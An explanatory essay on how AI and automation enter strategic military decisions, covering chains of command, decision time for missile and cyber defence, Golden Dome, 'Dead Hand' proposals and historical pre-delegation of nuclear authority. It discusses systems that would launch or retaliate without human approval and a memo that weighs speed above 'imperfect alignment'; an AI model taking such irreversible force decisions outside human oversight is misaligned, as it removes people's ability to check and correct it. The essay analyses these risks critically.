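# Human judgement, accountability and risk when machines share strategic military decisions

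## How strategic decisions are authorised, and where machines enter

A strategic military decision is one that starts, widens, escalates or ends the use of force, or a smaller decision that would have one of those effects if it were wrong. A president who orders an air campaign makes a strategic decision. So does a missile crew that fires at an unidentified aircraft over a tense border in peacetime, if the aircraft belongs to a neighbouring country that treats its loss as an act of war. Most military decisions are tactical, such as which bridge to bomb or when to cross a river. But some targeting decisions have strategic effects, a recent example being the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

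Governments ordinarily reserve strategic decisions for a very few people at the top. That arrangement comes under strain when events move faster than those people can confer, and when software helps detect, interpret and respond to threats.

Tactical decisions and the decision to go to war fall under different bodies of law. In *Computer says, “war”*, an article on artificial intelligence and the decision to go to war, Erskine and Miller (2026) place tactical choices under international humanitarian law, which governs how armed forces fight. The decision to go to war falls under the United Nations Charter, which prohibits states from resorting to force and lists explicit exceptions. Philosophers of war make the same distinction between *jus in bello* (law in war) and *jus ad bellum* (law on going to war). The missile crew at the border shows how easily a person can make a decision that falls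 under both without knowing it.

### The chain of command

The authority to order the use of force passes down a chain from the head of government through senior commanders to the people who operate the weapons. Countries arrange this chain differently. The American chain is easy to follow because Congress has set out its upper part in law.

Under the U.S. Constitution, Congress declares war, raises the forces and makes rules for them, while the president is their commander in chief, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The U.S. Code's *Combatant commands* provisions set the chain of command from the president to the secretary of defense, and from the secretary to the officer in charge of a combatant command, a standing headquarters that runs operations in one region or of one type. The president may send orders through the chairman of the Joint Chiefs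 of Staff, the country's most senior officer, but the chairman is not in the chain of command and does not command any forces.

The statute leaves much more open further down the chain of command. A combatant commander answers to the president and the secretary for the missions they assign, and may organise the chain below and assign command functions to subordinates. Whether an operator at a console may fire therefore depends on orders from above. Those orders may require central approval, where the top of the chain authorises a particular act before anyone carries it out, or they may grant general permission within stated limits. When leaders grant general permission before a crisis, to take effect if certain conditions arise, it is called pre-delegation.

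Governments accept the delays of central approval for several reasons, including political control. Force is supposed to serve a policy, and a battery commander cannot see the negotiations, alliances and public commitments that make up that policy. The U.S. Marine Corps' 1996 doctrinal manual, *Command and Control*, states that without command and control, random violence replaces force subordinated to policy. After the Second World War, President Truman and others wanted the armed services to work more closely together, but American lawmakers and other critics feared that a unified military might grow too strong for civilians to control. According to the Congressional Research Service, the compromise was a body of service chiefs that could advise but not command.

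Another reason is legal. Whether an exception in the Charter covers a use of force depends on facts about the state's whole situation, and somebody must be able to defend the answer afterwards. A leader who approved the act can at least be asked for reasons. Erskine and Miller point out that other governments and a state's own citizens expect a compelling justification for war, citing Britain's inquiry into the 2003 invasion of Iraq as an example of a state re-examining its own justification.

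In 1980 Operation Eagle Claw, an American attempt to rescue hostages from Iran, failed, and in 1983 the deployment of Marines to Beirut ended badly. Some observers blamed poor coordination, citing confusion over whether the individual services or the joint commanders were in charge. Congress responded with the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, which created the present chain of command.

None of this gives a leader firm control of events. The U.S. Marine Corps manual calls it a delusion to think that commanders can control a war with precision, and says their direct control weakens the farther they are from the fighting. Central approval works best when decisions are few and there is time to send them up the chain of command and back.

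### The decision cycle

The usual model of how a military decision unfolds is the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), devised by John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and fighter pilot. *Command and Control Theory*, a chapter in a U.S. Marine Corps manual, explains the steps. Commanders observe the situation, then orient to it by making estimates, assumptions and judgements until they have a coherent picture of what it means for them. They use that picture to decide, either at once or through a deliberate plan. Acting includes passing on the decision, supervising the people who carry it out and monitoring the results. The action changes the situation, so the cycle starts again.

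Most of the difficulty lies in orientation. A radar return indicates to an officer that something is approaching at a certain speed and height. Orientation means interpreting that return as an attack, an exercise or a radar fault, and that interpretation largely determines what happens next.

An organisation with several decision makers has several decision cycles running at once. The operator, the regional commander and the head of government each have their own, and the head of government's may take hours. Under central approval, the operator must wait between deciding and acting until the slower cycles above have finished. Delegation removes the wait, but it also removes the chance that someone higher up will interpret the same facts differently.

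Boyd's best-known advice was to operate "inside" an opponent's loop, so that the opponent is always responding to a situation that has already changed. He wanted variety, harmony and initiative as well as rapidity. Many readers have taken him to mean that the faster side wins, which makes automation appealing. However, a side that decides and acts faster while its orientation stays poor will make its mistakes sooner. In a foreword to Brown and Osinga's *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals* (2025), an edition of Boyd's lectures and slides, his biographer Grant Hammond writes that people have widely misrepresented the loop as a matter of tempo. Boyd caused some of the confusion himself. According to *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, he was using the phrase by the mid-1970s, still described the steps as a straight line in 1989, and worked on a sketch of the loop only in the early 1990s.

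### Two routes into the decision to use force

Computers have long had a place in this cycle. The 1996 U.S. Marine Corps manual assigns them tasks that people are too slow to do, such as steering a missile in flight, and reserves tactics and strategy for people with experience and intuition. By 2018, lawyers were asking what would happen if machines took on the work reserved for people. That year, Deeks, Lubell and Murray predicted in *Machine learning, artificial intelligence, and the use of force by states* that governments would inevitably use machine learning to inform decisions about resorting to force.

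Erskine and Miller describe two ways this could happen. In automated self-defence, a system chooses a response to an apparent attack and carries it out without a person approving that act. The state has in effect handed a machine the decision to start a conflict in that situation, at that moment. Their examples are autonomous underwater or aerial vehicles that meet and escalate against each other, and automatic retaliation for a cyber attack.

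The other route is decision support, in which software predicts what an adversary will do or recommends a course of action, and human leaders make the final decision on whether to use force. In Boyd's cycle, decision support enters at observation and orientation, whereas automated self-defence runs through every stage.

Erskine and Miller call a more direct role for AI in strategic decisions "imminent and inevitable", but later in the same article they grant that the proposal remains speculative, which fits their evidence better. They cite reported trials of software that predicts enemy attacks, one by the consultancy Rhombus Power and another by contractors working with American special forces. They also cite agreements of late 2024 through which Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI made their models available for defence work. One resulting product, a version of Meta's Llama model that Scale AI adapted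 for military users, was marketed as able to help them plan operations. None of this evidence shows a head of government consulting a model before going to war. Their claim about AI's indirect role is better supported, since intelligence agencies already use AI to collect and analyse the material from which leaders form their picture of a threat.

Decision support may not be the safer route, even though a person still decides. An essay in E-International Relations (2022) argues that a military decision is the output of a process, so changing the process changes the output. American staffs, for example, identify "decision points" before an operation, moments at which the commander will have to choose. They list in a spreadsheet which course of action fits which events, and during the operation they compare incoming reports with the list. If software takes over the comparison, the commander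 still chooses, but the software determines when the commander is told that a decision point has come and how the facts are described.

### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers use three phrases for a person's place in such a process. As Erskine and Miller define them, a human is *in the loop* when the system cannot act until a person starts the action. The human is *on the loop* when the system can choose and carry out an action by itself while a person watches and can stop it. When the human is *out of the loop*, the system runs after its initial set-up with no one overseeing or interfering.

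The phrases describe how people run a machine, and one machine may allow all three. An air-defence crew, for example, might have a radar, a battery of missiles and software that classifies whatever the radar detects. In the first setting, the software marks a contact as hostile and recommends firing, but no missile launches unless the officer presses a button. In the second, the software starts a twenty-second countdown to firing, which the officer can cancel. In the third, the crew defines a sector of sky and a range of speeds, switches the system on and takes shelter, and the battery fires at anything that meets those criteria.

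The radar, missiles and software are the same in all three arrangements, but the result of doing nothing differs. An officer in the loop who hesitates, or is looking at another screen, prevents a shot, whereas the same hesitation by an officer on the loop allows it. A crew out of the loop made its last decision when it chose the sector and speeds, perhaps hours earlier and with no particular aircraft in mind.

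Decision support keeps a person in the loop by definition, and governments have promised not to give machines a larger role in decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States has pledged since 2022 to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision on nuclear use, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that such decisions should stay under human control. Erskine and Miller welcome the promise but think it is insufficient, because a president with sole authority to launch could still do little more than endorse a machine's conclusion without being able to understand or check it.

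### Authority, control, judgement, responsibility, accountability

Discussions of these arrangements often use five words interchangeably. Applying them to one event helps to distinguish them. Suppose the crew has chosen the twenty-second setting. An airliner strays off course, the software marks it as hostile, the officer lets the countdown run, and the passengers die.

Authority is the recognised right to decide, and it belongs to an office and is exercised by whoever holds that office. The officer had authority because superiors had given that post the right to let the battery fire within certain limits. The battery fires under the authority of the people who switched it on and has none of its own.

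Control is the power to steer what happens, or to stop it. Soldiers traditionally see it as something seniors impose on juniors. The U.S. Marine Corps manual instead describes command as the decisions a commander sends out, and control as the feedback that lets the commander adjust. On that view, the officer had a working cancel button but, to have control, also needed to learn within twenty seconds that the contact might be an airliner.

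Judgement is a person's own assessment of the facts and the stakes, when that assessment can change the outcome. An officer who asked why a supposed attacker was flying slowly along a civil air route was using judgement, while one with the same authority and controls who read the word "hostile" and waited was not. How much judgement official rules require is a separate question.

Responsibility can mean a duty, as when the U.S. Code makes a combatant commander responsible for assigned missions. It can also mean that a person can fairly be blamed or credited for something that has already happened. The officer, the commander who chose that setting near an air route, or the engineers who tuned the software might be to blame for the airliner, or they might share the blame.

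Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone entitled to judge it and impose consequences. This duty does not always fall on the people who deserve blame. An officer may have to appear before a board of inquiry and be cleared, while the machine's engineers may never be summoned even if they were at fault.

The Marine Corps manual combines the last two words, defining responsibility as "accountability for results" and requiring it to match authority. The definition does little harm when a commander saw the facts, weighed them and gave the order, because all five words apply to the same person. In the case of the airliner, they may apply to several people or to nobody in particular.

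The inquiry into the airliner would have to ask who is accountable for the deaths, whether the officer, the superiors who delegated the right to fire, or the people who built and approved the system. It would also have to ask what judgement the officer could still exercise in those twenty seconds. Finally, it would have to ask who should bear the risk of error, since a crew that waits to be sure protects the passengers of a stray airliner but exposes the people the battery defends to a real attack. A government that shares its decisions about war with machines has to answer the same three questions, with far more lives at risk whether it acts or waits.

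## How much time there is to decide

Whether an operator can wait for central approval is largely a matter of subtraction. An attack takes a certain time to do its damage, but the defender cannot spend all of that time deciding, because sensors have to notice the attack, orders have to travel and weapons have to work. The remainder is the available decision time:

available decision time = time until the effect − detection − transmission − execution

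In the earlier example of the air-defence crew, a hostile aircraft might be 120 seconds from the city. If the radar and software take 40 seconds to find and classify it, the order to fire takes 10 seconds to reach the battery, and the missile flies for 50 seconds, the officer has 20 seconds to decide. That might be enough for an officer with delegated authority to fire, but not for one who must first telephone a headquarters that takes three minutes to answer, even if the people there have excellent judgement.

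Central approval is therefore feasible only when it takes less time than the formula allows. The "effect" is whatever event the decider is trying to act before, so a government that changes its aim also changes its deadline. Much of the dispute over machines and nuclear weapons depends on this link between aim and deadline.

### Missiles in flight

A land-based intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States from Russia, and a submarine-launched missile about 15, according to *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019), by the American nuclear deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin. The article estimates that the president would have "at most, six minutes" to decide, but doesn't tie that figure to a particular weapon. Their 2024 follow-up, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, estimates less than ten minutes to absorb the warning, review the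 options and choose.

The president has less than 10 minutes of an ICBM's 30-minute flight to make a decision, because other steps take up the rest. Satellites must detect the heat of the launch, and long-range radars must confirm it. The president, perhaps already on the way to a bunker, must reach the secretary of defense and the commander of U.S. Strategic Command by telephone. If the aim is to launch American missiles before the incoming warheads destroy them, there must also be time for the order to reach the crews and for the missiles to leave.

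If those steps also took 20 minutes in a submarine attack, the time left to decide would be minus five minutes. Officials would surely cut some steps short, but a president who insisted on the full procedure would still be deciding after the first warheads had landed.

Lowther and McGiffin also quote Rich Moore, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, who says a hypersonic cruise missile would take perhaps six minutes from launch to strike. At five times the speed of sound, the speed they cite, a missile travels roughly 600 kilometres in that time. Moore's figure therefore fits a target fairly close to the launcher, such as a coastal city with a hostile submarine offshore.

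Nobody has good figures for how long a president would take to decide. Lowther and McGiffin admit they do not know whether the present system would allow a timely and accurate decision. They add that presidents do not take part in the regular nuclear exercises, so a president would be going through the process for the first time.

### Hitting a missile while its engine burns

Missile defence has the tightest deadline. An ICBM's engines burn for about three minutes, which is called the boost phase. According to *The Golden Dome Proposal* (2026), a seminar by the physicist Frederick Lamb, the warhead then coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes and descends through the atmosphere in about 30 seconds. A defender who hits the missile during the boost phase stops all its warheads before it can release decoys. Golden Dome, the national missile defence that President Trump ordered in January 2025,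 may include interceptors in orbit for this purpose.

*Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (American Physical Society, 2025) calculates the timing of an interception using models of two North Korean missiles. An interceptor cannot usefully launch until computers have a firing solution, a path on which it can meet the missile. It must then reach the missile early enough to protect the whole continental United States.

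| Time after the missile's launch | Hwasong-15 (liquid fuel) | Hwasong-18 (solid fuel) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors detect the launch | about 45 seconds | about 30 seconds |
| Computers have a firing solution | about 65 seconds | about 45 seconds |
| Latest useful moment to hit the missile | about 260 seconds | about 145 seconds |
| Time left for the interceptor's flight | about 195 seconds | about 100 seconds |

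None of this includes decision time, by which APS means any extra seconds spent checking whether the sensors have found an ICBM, some other missile or a decoy. Thirty seconds of decision time would shorten a fast interceptor's reach by about 120 kilometres against the Hwasong-15 and about 135 kilometres against the solid-fuel Hwasong-18. The 135-kilometre loss would remove the last places near North Korea from which interceptors on ships or drones could safely reach the Hwasong-18.

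Orbiting interceptors avoid the problem of where to put a ship, but each one passes over a launch site only briefly, so the defender needs a great many of them. APS estimates that stopping one Hwasong-18 would take at least 1,600 if the system fires almost automatically. In *The "Golden Dome"*, an abstract for a physics meeting in April 2026, Lamb estimates that a system with 30 seconds to assess the launch would need 4,000 interceptors for one solid-fuel missile and 40,000 for ten missiles. The APS estimate leaves out some northern cities, so the 30 seconds don't explain the whole difference between 1,600 and 4,000. Lamb does say, however, that more time to decide would require substantially more interceptors. The time available therefore depends on what a government will pay as well as on physics.

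Lamb also thinks that a system would usually need those 30 seconds to establish that the rocket is an ICBM on an attacking path. A machine that fires at 45 seconds avoids the delay of an officer's hesitation, but it also acts before the better evidence is available. APS is somewhat hopeful that better sensors and machine learning could improve the early estimate, though nobody has yet measured by how much.

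Shooting down the wrong rocket could itself be a strategic decision, for instance if it was carrying another country's satellite. Intercepting an actual missile is also risky, because the interceptor may stop the missile without destroying its warhead. APS warns that a live warhead from North Korea could then come down in China, Russia, Canada or another part of the United States.

### Golden Dome in late 2026

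The programme's head, General Michael Guetlein of the Space Force, set out two stages in September. The first, due by 2028, will connect existing military systems to stop an attack by a "rogue" state or a surprise strike on American leaders. The second, due by 2035, will add newer technology such as directed-energy weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026).

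Golden Dome may never include orbital interceptors. Twelve companies are competing to build prototypes, and they passed the first of four tests in August. ExecutiveGov's *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors* lists flight tests from 2027, a final test against a missile in 2029 and possible purchases from 2030. But Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Leader Questions Feasibility Of Space-Based Interceptors* reports that Guetlein has said he will not produce boost-phase interceptors unless they prove affordable and scalable. He estimates that the whole programme will cost $185 billion. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system meeting Trump's full order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years, with 7,800 satellites to engage ten ICBMs, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest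 Cost* (2026). DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that Guetlein's deputy, Marcia Holmes, said in November that work was continuing with money from fiscal 2026.

Officials have been fairly open about automation. Guetlein wants operators to be able to choose how much of it to use, "from none to fully automated" (Defense Daily, *Golden Dome's Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test*, 2026). He expects fighting to become too fast for people to keep up with, and to involve too much sensor data and too many weapons, across too large an area, for them to manage by hand. The problem of scale would apply even to warheads in mid-flight, when a person might have minutes to consider one target but not each of hundreds. A year earlier, Defense One (2025) reported that Dan Wald, of the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, had described moving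 people from "in the loop" to "on the loop" of missile defence.

In September Guetlein said that command and control could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and grow more automated as the threat accelerates. In *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026) support the programme but object that he does not say who would adjust the level of automation. They ask who decides that the threat has accelerated, and what happens if an enemy learns which signals change that level.

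A surprise strike on American leaders would come while the slider was at its peacetime setting, with a person approving each shot. On the APS timings, that setting leaves boost-phase interceptors almost useless against a solid-fuel missile. The system's first stage avoids this problem because it relies on existing defences, which attack warheads later in flight. If orbital interceptors do join the system, a government will have to automate them in peacetime or accept that they offer little protection against the surprise attack Golden Dome is supposed to meet first.

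### Cyber attacks

In cyber defence, the time to respond often starts when a software flaw becomes public. Attackers then write code to exploit it while defenders write, test and install a fix. A 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief takes its figures from the Zero Day Clock, a tracker maintained by a group of security researchers. The average time from disclosure to the first known attack fell to about a year around 2021, a month in 2025, and a week and then a day in 2026. The tracker projects that later in 2026 it will fall to an hour, and by 2028 to a minute.

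If there is a day to decide, a person can still approve a repair that is ready to install. If there is only an hour, someone with the authority to approve it has to be on watch, and a minute is too short for any human review. The trend makes a fair case for letting software install certain repairs or cut off an infected machine without human approval, although the projection may prove wrong and the first attack anywhere in the world does not hit every network at once.

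It makes a much weaker case for automatic retaliation, which Erskine and Miller raised as a possibility, because the deadline applies only to closing the hole. Once the defenders have closed it, or failed to, a government can take a week to work out who attacked and how to respond.

### Imposed deadlines and chosen tempo

These deadlines all come from physics or an enemy, but others come from the commander's own plan. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) separates an "inherent" scarcity of time, as in nuclear warning, from an "induced" scarcity that superiors create when they expect people to keep pace with a machine. Plainer names for the two are imposed deadline and chosen tempo. A simple test is to ask what would happen if the decider took twice as long. The deadline is imposed if a warhead would land, and the tempo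 is chosen if a staff officer would miss a weekly quota.

Their example of induced scarcity is Israel's reported use of AI to select bombing targets in Gaza. Anonymous sources told the magazines +972 and Local Call that one system had raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, and that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. One source described spending about 20 seconds on each target marked by another system before authorising a strike. If the accounts are accurate, this review was about as short as the air-defence officer's, but no missile was on its way, and the commanders could have allowed more time by approving fewer strikes.

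Some deadlines are partly a matter of choice. A mobile missile launcher may drive away in ten minutes, so anyone who wants to destroy it there has to act within that time. But they can also choose to let it leave, and that choice depends partly on whether the launcher is about to fire.

The Pentagon has made speed official policy. In January 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, sent senior officials and commanders a memorandum, the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) of the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense. He calls military AI a race in which "speed wins" and orders monthly reports on how fast seven leading projects deploy their systems and how quickly those systems complete an operational cycle. One project, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Hegseth also tells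 officials to approach risk trade-offs as if the country were at war.

Most of the memorandum concerns the speed of adoption. Hegseth wants new commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release and a monthly board to remove bureaucratic barriers. A department could buy software quickly and still give commanders as much time as they have now to decide whether to fire. But a project that reports its operational cycle time every month has a reason to shorten human review, whether or not an enemy makes this necessary.

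Hegseth also writes that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", that is, of systems that do not quite do what their users intend. He estimates neither risk. The claim may hold for software that sorts supply requests, where mistakes do little harm and are easy to correct. Applying it to a system that advises on whether an attack has begun would need a separate argument, which the memorandum does not provide.

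In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, Annett (2026), a writer at the Pentagon's own university, expects faster decisions to be decisive, partly because they leave opponents less room for political intervention. Yet she recommends that the department judge its systems by the quality of decisions and by how well commanders can control escalation, so a shorter decision cycle can succeed on Hegseth's measure but fail on hers.

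### The argument from speed

Advocates of delegation to machines usually reason from the shortage of time. Set out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The enemy can act faster than leaders can approve a response.
2. A decision that comes too late loses something vital.
3. A machine can decide in time, with a tolerable rate of error.
4. Nothing else would give leaders enough time.
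5. Leaders should therefore delegate the decision to a machine.

Lowther and McGiffin's 2019 proposal is the strongest form of the argument, because responding late would do more harm here than anywhere else. They suggested that the president decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. An AI system would then detect an attack, match it to an approved response and order the forces to carry it out. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system was a way to retaliate if Soviet leaders were dead or cut off. The proposed American system would go further by assessing the incoming attack and choosing the response.

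The follow-up proposes a more careful system, in which the president would work through scenarios with advisers in peacetime and record a preferred response to each. In manual mode, the system would show the president the recorded response that best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would authorise that response itself. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the enemy so, to try to deter an attack.

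Many readers in 2019 were appalled by Lowther and McGiffin's plan, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) compared it to the doomsday machine in Stanley Kubrick's film. Lowther and McGiffin had anticipated that comparison, which does little to answer their argument. They were addressing a real problem, because a president might have a few minutes to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Each of their premises should be tested separately.

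The first claim is true of some attacks, but the article overstates what has changed. It says itself that flight times of 30 and 15 minutes go back to the beginning of the missile age. The hypersonic glide vehicles it warns of travel at nearly 20 times the speed of sound, but that is no faster than an ordinary ICBM warhead, which travels at more than seven kilometres a second. The new weapons leave less time to decide mainly because they are harder to detect. If sensors first detect a cruise missile one minute before it lands, an automatic system also has only one minute, and little evidence to work with. Software that detected the missile sooner would help a president as much as it would help an automatic system.

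The second premise depends on what would be lost by launching late. Launching American missiles does not stop Russian ones that are already in the air. A quick launch might destroy weapons that the enemy had held back, and Lowther and McGiffin do mention limiting damage to the United States. But their main concern is deterrence, which requires an enemy to believe that retaliation will come, though not necessarily within half an hour.

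If enough weapons would survive a first strike, in submarines or on mobile launchers, the president can wait to see whether warheads explode before deciding. The ten-minute limit then no longer applies, because the decision doesn't have to come before the first warhead arrives. Lowther and McGiffin list this as one of three alternatives and grant that it could deter an attack. They object that it means accepting many American deaths, and perhaps the loss of the country's leaders. But a first strike would kill those people under the automated plan as well. The loss of leaders is a better objection, since surviving submarines are of little use if nobody is left to give them orders. That is a reason to arrange who decides next, which could be another person rather than a machine.

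Cost is another argument against survivable forces. The 2019 modernisation plan was already priced at $494 billion over ten years, and replacing missiles in silos with mobile ones would have meant rewriting much of it. Lowther and McGiffin give no price for the AI system, so it is unclear which would cost more.

Amoroso and his co-authors offer the most useful criticism of the third premise, that a machine can decide in time with tolerable error. Nobody can tell from a high test score whether a particular alarm is true. Machine-learning systems also make mistakes that a person would not, and their workings are often too opaque to check quickly. Because one false alarm could start a nuclear war, somebody has to verify the output, and this may use up the time that the machine saved. Amoroso and his co-authors do not measure how long verification takes, and it need not always take long, since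 checking one reported launch by radar is quicker than searching the whole sky. But if leaders skip the check to save time, they are trusting the machine when its reliability is in doubt.

Lowther and McGiffin answer that several algorithms of different design would have to agree before a warning went forward, and that any disagreement would bring in a human. This is a sensible design for a warning system, but it leaves people to decide the ambiguous cases, for which they will need the most time. Agreement is also less reassuring if every algorithm reads the same faulty sensor. APS similarly notes that firing more interceptors does not help if they all share one flaw. Lowther and McGiffin also acknowledge that a system for recognising nuclear attack has no real attacks to learn from.

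They never quite assert the fourth premise, that nothing else would give leaders enough time. Besides survivable forces, they consider better warning of an enemy's preparations, and new American missiles close enough to threaten the enemy with the same short deadline. A government that learns of preparations a day early can disperse its bombers, move its leaders apart or telephone the other capital, so relying on earlier warning would not require a policy of striking first, although they say it would. The missiles are meant to push the enemy towards arms control, but they would give it the same reason to automate.

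The follow-up contains another way to gain time, although it is not presented as one. A president who has rehearsed, thought through the scenarios and recorded some preferences would need fewer minutes to decide after a warning. Manual mode allows all of this preparation and leaves the decision to the president. Automatic mode would further save only the president's last few minutes of judgement, which is unnecessary for retaliation from survivable forces.

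Leaders can also let machines take a first step that people can reverse. Gopalaswamy and Dant point to Israel's civil-defence command, whose radars can trigger a public warning within seconds without human approval, because officials wrote and rehearsed the rules beforehand. A false warning disrupts people's day by sending them to shelters needlessly, but they recover by evening. Disconnecting a computer network is similarly reversible. Such steps can still do harm, since an enemy may mistake the dispersal of bombers for preparation to attack, and disconnecting a hospital's network can lead to deaths. But these steps are far easier to undo than a missile launch.

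The argument from speed is strongest for boost-phase interceptors. The deadline is real and too short for a telephone call, and no holding action will stop the missile. If the interceptor misses, the warhead still coasts for 20 minutes or more within reach of other, imperfect defences. A government that wants boost-phase defence has to let a machine fire and accept that it will sometimes do so before anyone can be sure what the rocket is. It would need to write the rules for firing, and decide who may change them, long before a launch.

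## Delegating authority in advance

Governments wrote rules of this kind long before anyone proposed giving them to an AI system. In the 1950s, American officials feared that a Soviet attack would kill the president or cut him off before he could give an order. President Eisenhower responded with pre-delegation, telling a few senior commanders, secretly and in writing, when they could use nuclear weapons without asking him.

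### Eisenhower's instructions

Eisenhower first authorised the use of atomic weapons for air defence in April 1956, covering attacks on the United States and its coastal approaches, as a White House official recorded in *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*. A broader authorisation followed in May 1957. A text from that February, described in The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)*, allowed commanders to use only the number and size of weapons they needed, and only against necessary military targets. It required them to report to the president immediately afterwards.

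Detailed instructions were not ready until late 1959. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* contains the version for the head of Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers, though large parts are still secret. The commander could act alone only when the urgency "clearly does not permit" a decision by the president or a successor. He had to ensure that nobody assumed the authority through "accident or misinformation", and the authority lapsed as soon as he could reach the president. Before retaliating for a nuclear attack on the United States, officers had to identify the enemy responsible and authenticate the attack by procedures the president had approved.

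Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, describes the attacks that would have allowed commanders to use nuclear weapons under these instructions. They included a submarine launching missiles at the United States, an attack on a major American force, and a major assault on foreign territory that such a force occupied. Minor clashes did not count. But the instructions mostly did not specify whether an attack on forces abroad had to be nuclear, so if Soviet tanks had overrun the Americans in West Germany, the commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first.

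Commanders' freedom to act varied with the target. They could fire at incoming bombers, or at submarines about to launch missiles, without consulting anyone. In other cases, according to the National Security Archive, they had to "make every effort" to consult the president, as far as this was consistent with preserving their command. If the Soviet Union attacked only American forces overseas, commanders who could not reach the president could strike the attackers but not Soviet territory.

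Eisenhower worked on the wording himself. He thought delegating to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", and he wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions. They were not to pass the authority down without his approval. Burr recounts that in November 1959 Eisenhower asked the deputy secretary of defense, Thomas Gates, to meet them and make sure they were of "one mind" about the "letter and spirit" of the text.

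Despite these precautions, the White House aide McGeorge Bundy warned President Kennedy in January 1961 that a subordinate facing a substantial Russian military action could start a nuclear war on his own initiative, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). Kennedy left the instructions in place, and President Johnson approved an updated version in 1964, the same year he publicly denied that any such authority existed. By some accounts, the Pacific commander, Admiral Harry Felt, lost contact with Washington for part of every day and passed his authority down to his own subordinates, which Eisenhower had tried to prevent.

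### Perimeter

The Soviet Union developed its own system, Perimeter. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* reports that Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel, said it entered service in 1985. Its best-established component is a set of rockets that carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. As they fly across the country, they send the launch order directly to missiles in their silos.

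Experts disagree about who or what gives that order. Blair (1993) based *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system. American officials confirmed parts of their accounts. He described a small team carrying out mechanical procedures at a radio station while automatic equipment did everything else. Once the General Staff had activated it, the equipment would detect nearby nuclear explosions and a break in communications, then form and transmit the order to launch.

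Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes a larger role for people. Soviet leaders would first issue a "preliminary command", which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order and authorised a reserve command post to give one under certain conditions. The post had to confirm that nuclear explosions had occurred and that the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were gone. It is unknown how much freedom the post's operators then had.

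Podvig also reports that Soviet officials in the 1980s discussed an automatic mode, which they would switch on in a period of threat after warning the enemy. Lowther and McGiffin later proposed something similar for the United States. The documents indicate that the idea lacked support among Soviet leaders and that the system never operated that way. Podvig's account is the more persuasive because it draws on documents as well as recollections. However, the Soviet record is fragmentary, and Russia may have changed its procedures since.

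Even if an officer at the reserve post makes the final decision, Perimeter's rockets bypass the missile crews, who might otherwise question the order or refuse to carry it out.

### Cyber operations

Approval of cyber operations has also moved down the chain of command, in less extreme conditions. When John Bolton became President Trump's national security adviser in 2018, he found the approval process "frozen solid". That year Trump signed NSPM-13, a classified directive. The Pentagon's general counsel later said it let the president delegate "well-defined authorities" over "time-sensitive" operations to the secretary of defense. CyberScoop's *Biden set to approve expansive authorities for Pentagon* quotes both descriptions. The Washington Post, quoted in PJ Media's *White House Authorizes “Offensive Operations” As Part of New Cyber Security Strategy* (2018), reported that the quicker process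 generally covered operations that would not count as a use of force, kill anyone, destroy property or seriously harm an economy.

The military used these powers in 2018 to disrupt internet access at a Russian "troll farm" that had spread disinformation around the 2016 election. The State Department objected that the directive put military priorities above diplomacy. The directive also largely stopped diplomats from telling other countries when an operation used infrastructure on their territory. According to CyberScoop, a revision sent to President Biden in 2022 would give the White House details of planned operations well in advance and let other agencies formally dispute them, but the Pentagon kept most of its authority. Congress had waited more than a year to see the original directive, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Receives Long Awaited Memorandum From White House on Cyber Policy*.

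In August 2026 Trump extended delegation beyond the armed forces with a memorandum that lets vetted private companies carry out cyber operations against foreign criminal groups. Two officials, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, must approve each operation in writing, according to Help Net Security's *White House authorizes private US companies to hack foreign criminal networks* (2026). The officials cannot approve an operation likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or to amount to a use of force or armed attack under international law. A company that hits an American system by mistake must stop and report it immediately.

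To apply that ceiling, the two officials must judge beforehand how far the damage will go and whether another government will regard it as an attack. Malicious code can spread, for example, from a criminal's server to a hospital on the same network.

### Mission command

Eisenhower's instructions and the cyber directives cover particular kinds of action. Armies also use a more general form of delegation called mission command, in which a superior says what to achieve and why, and subordinates choose how to do it. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the Prussian army of about 150 years ago. NATO has adopted it as its overarching philosophy of command, though armies practise it in quite different ways.

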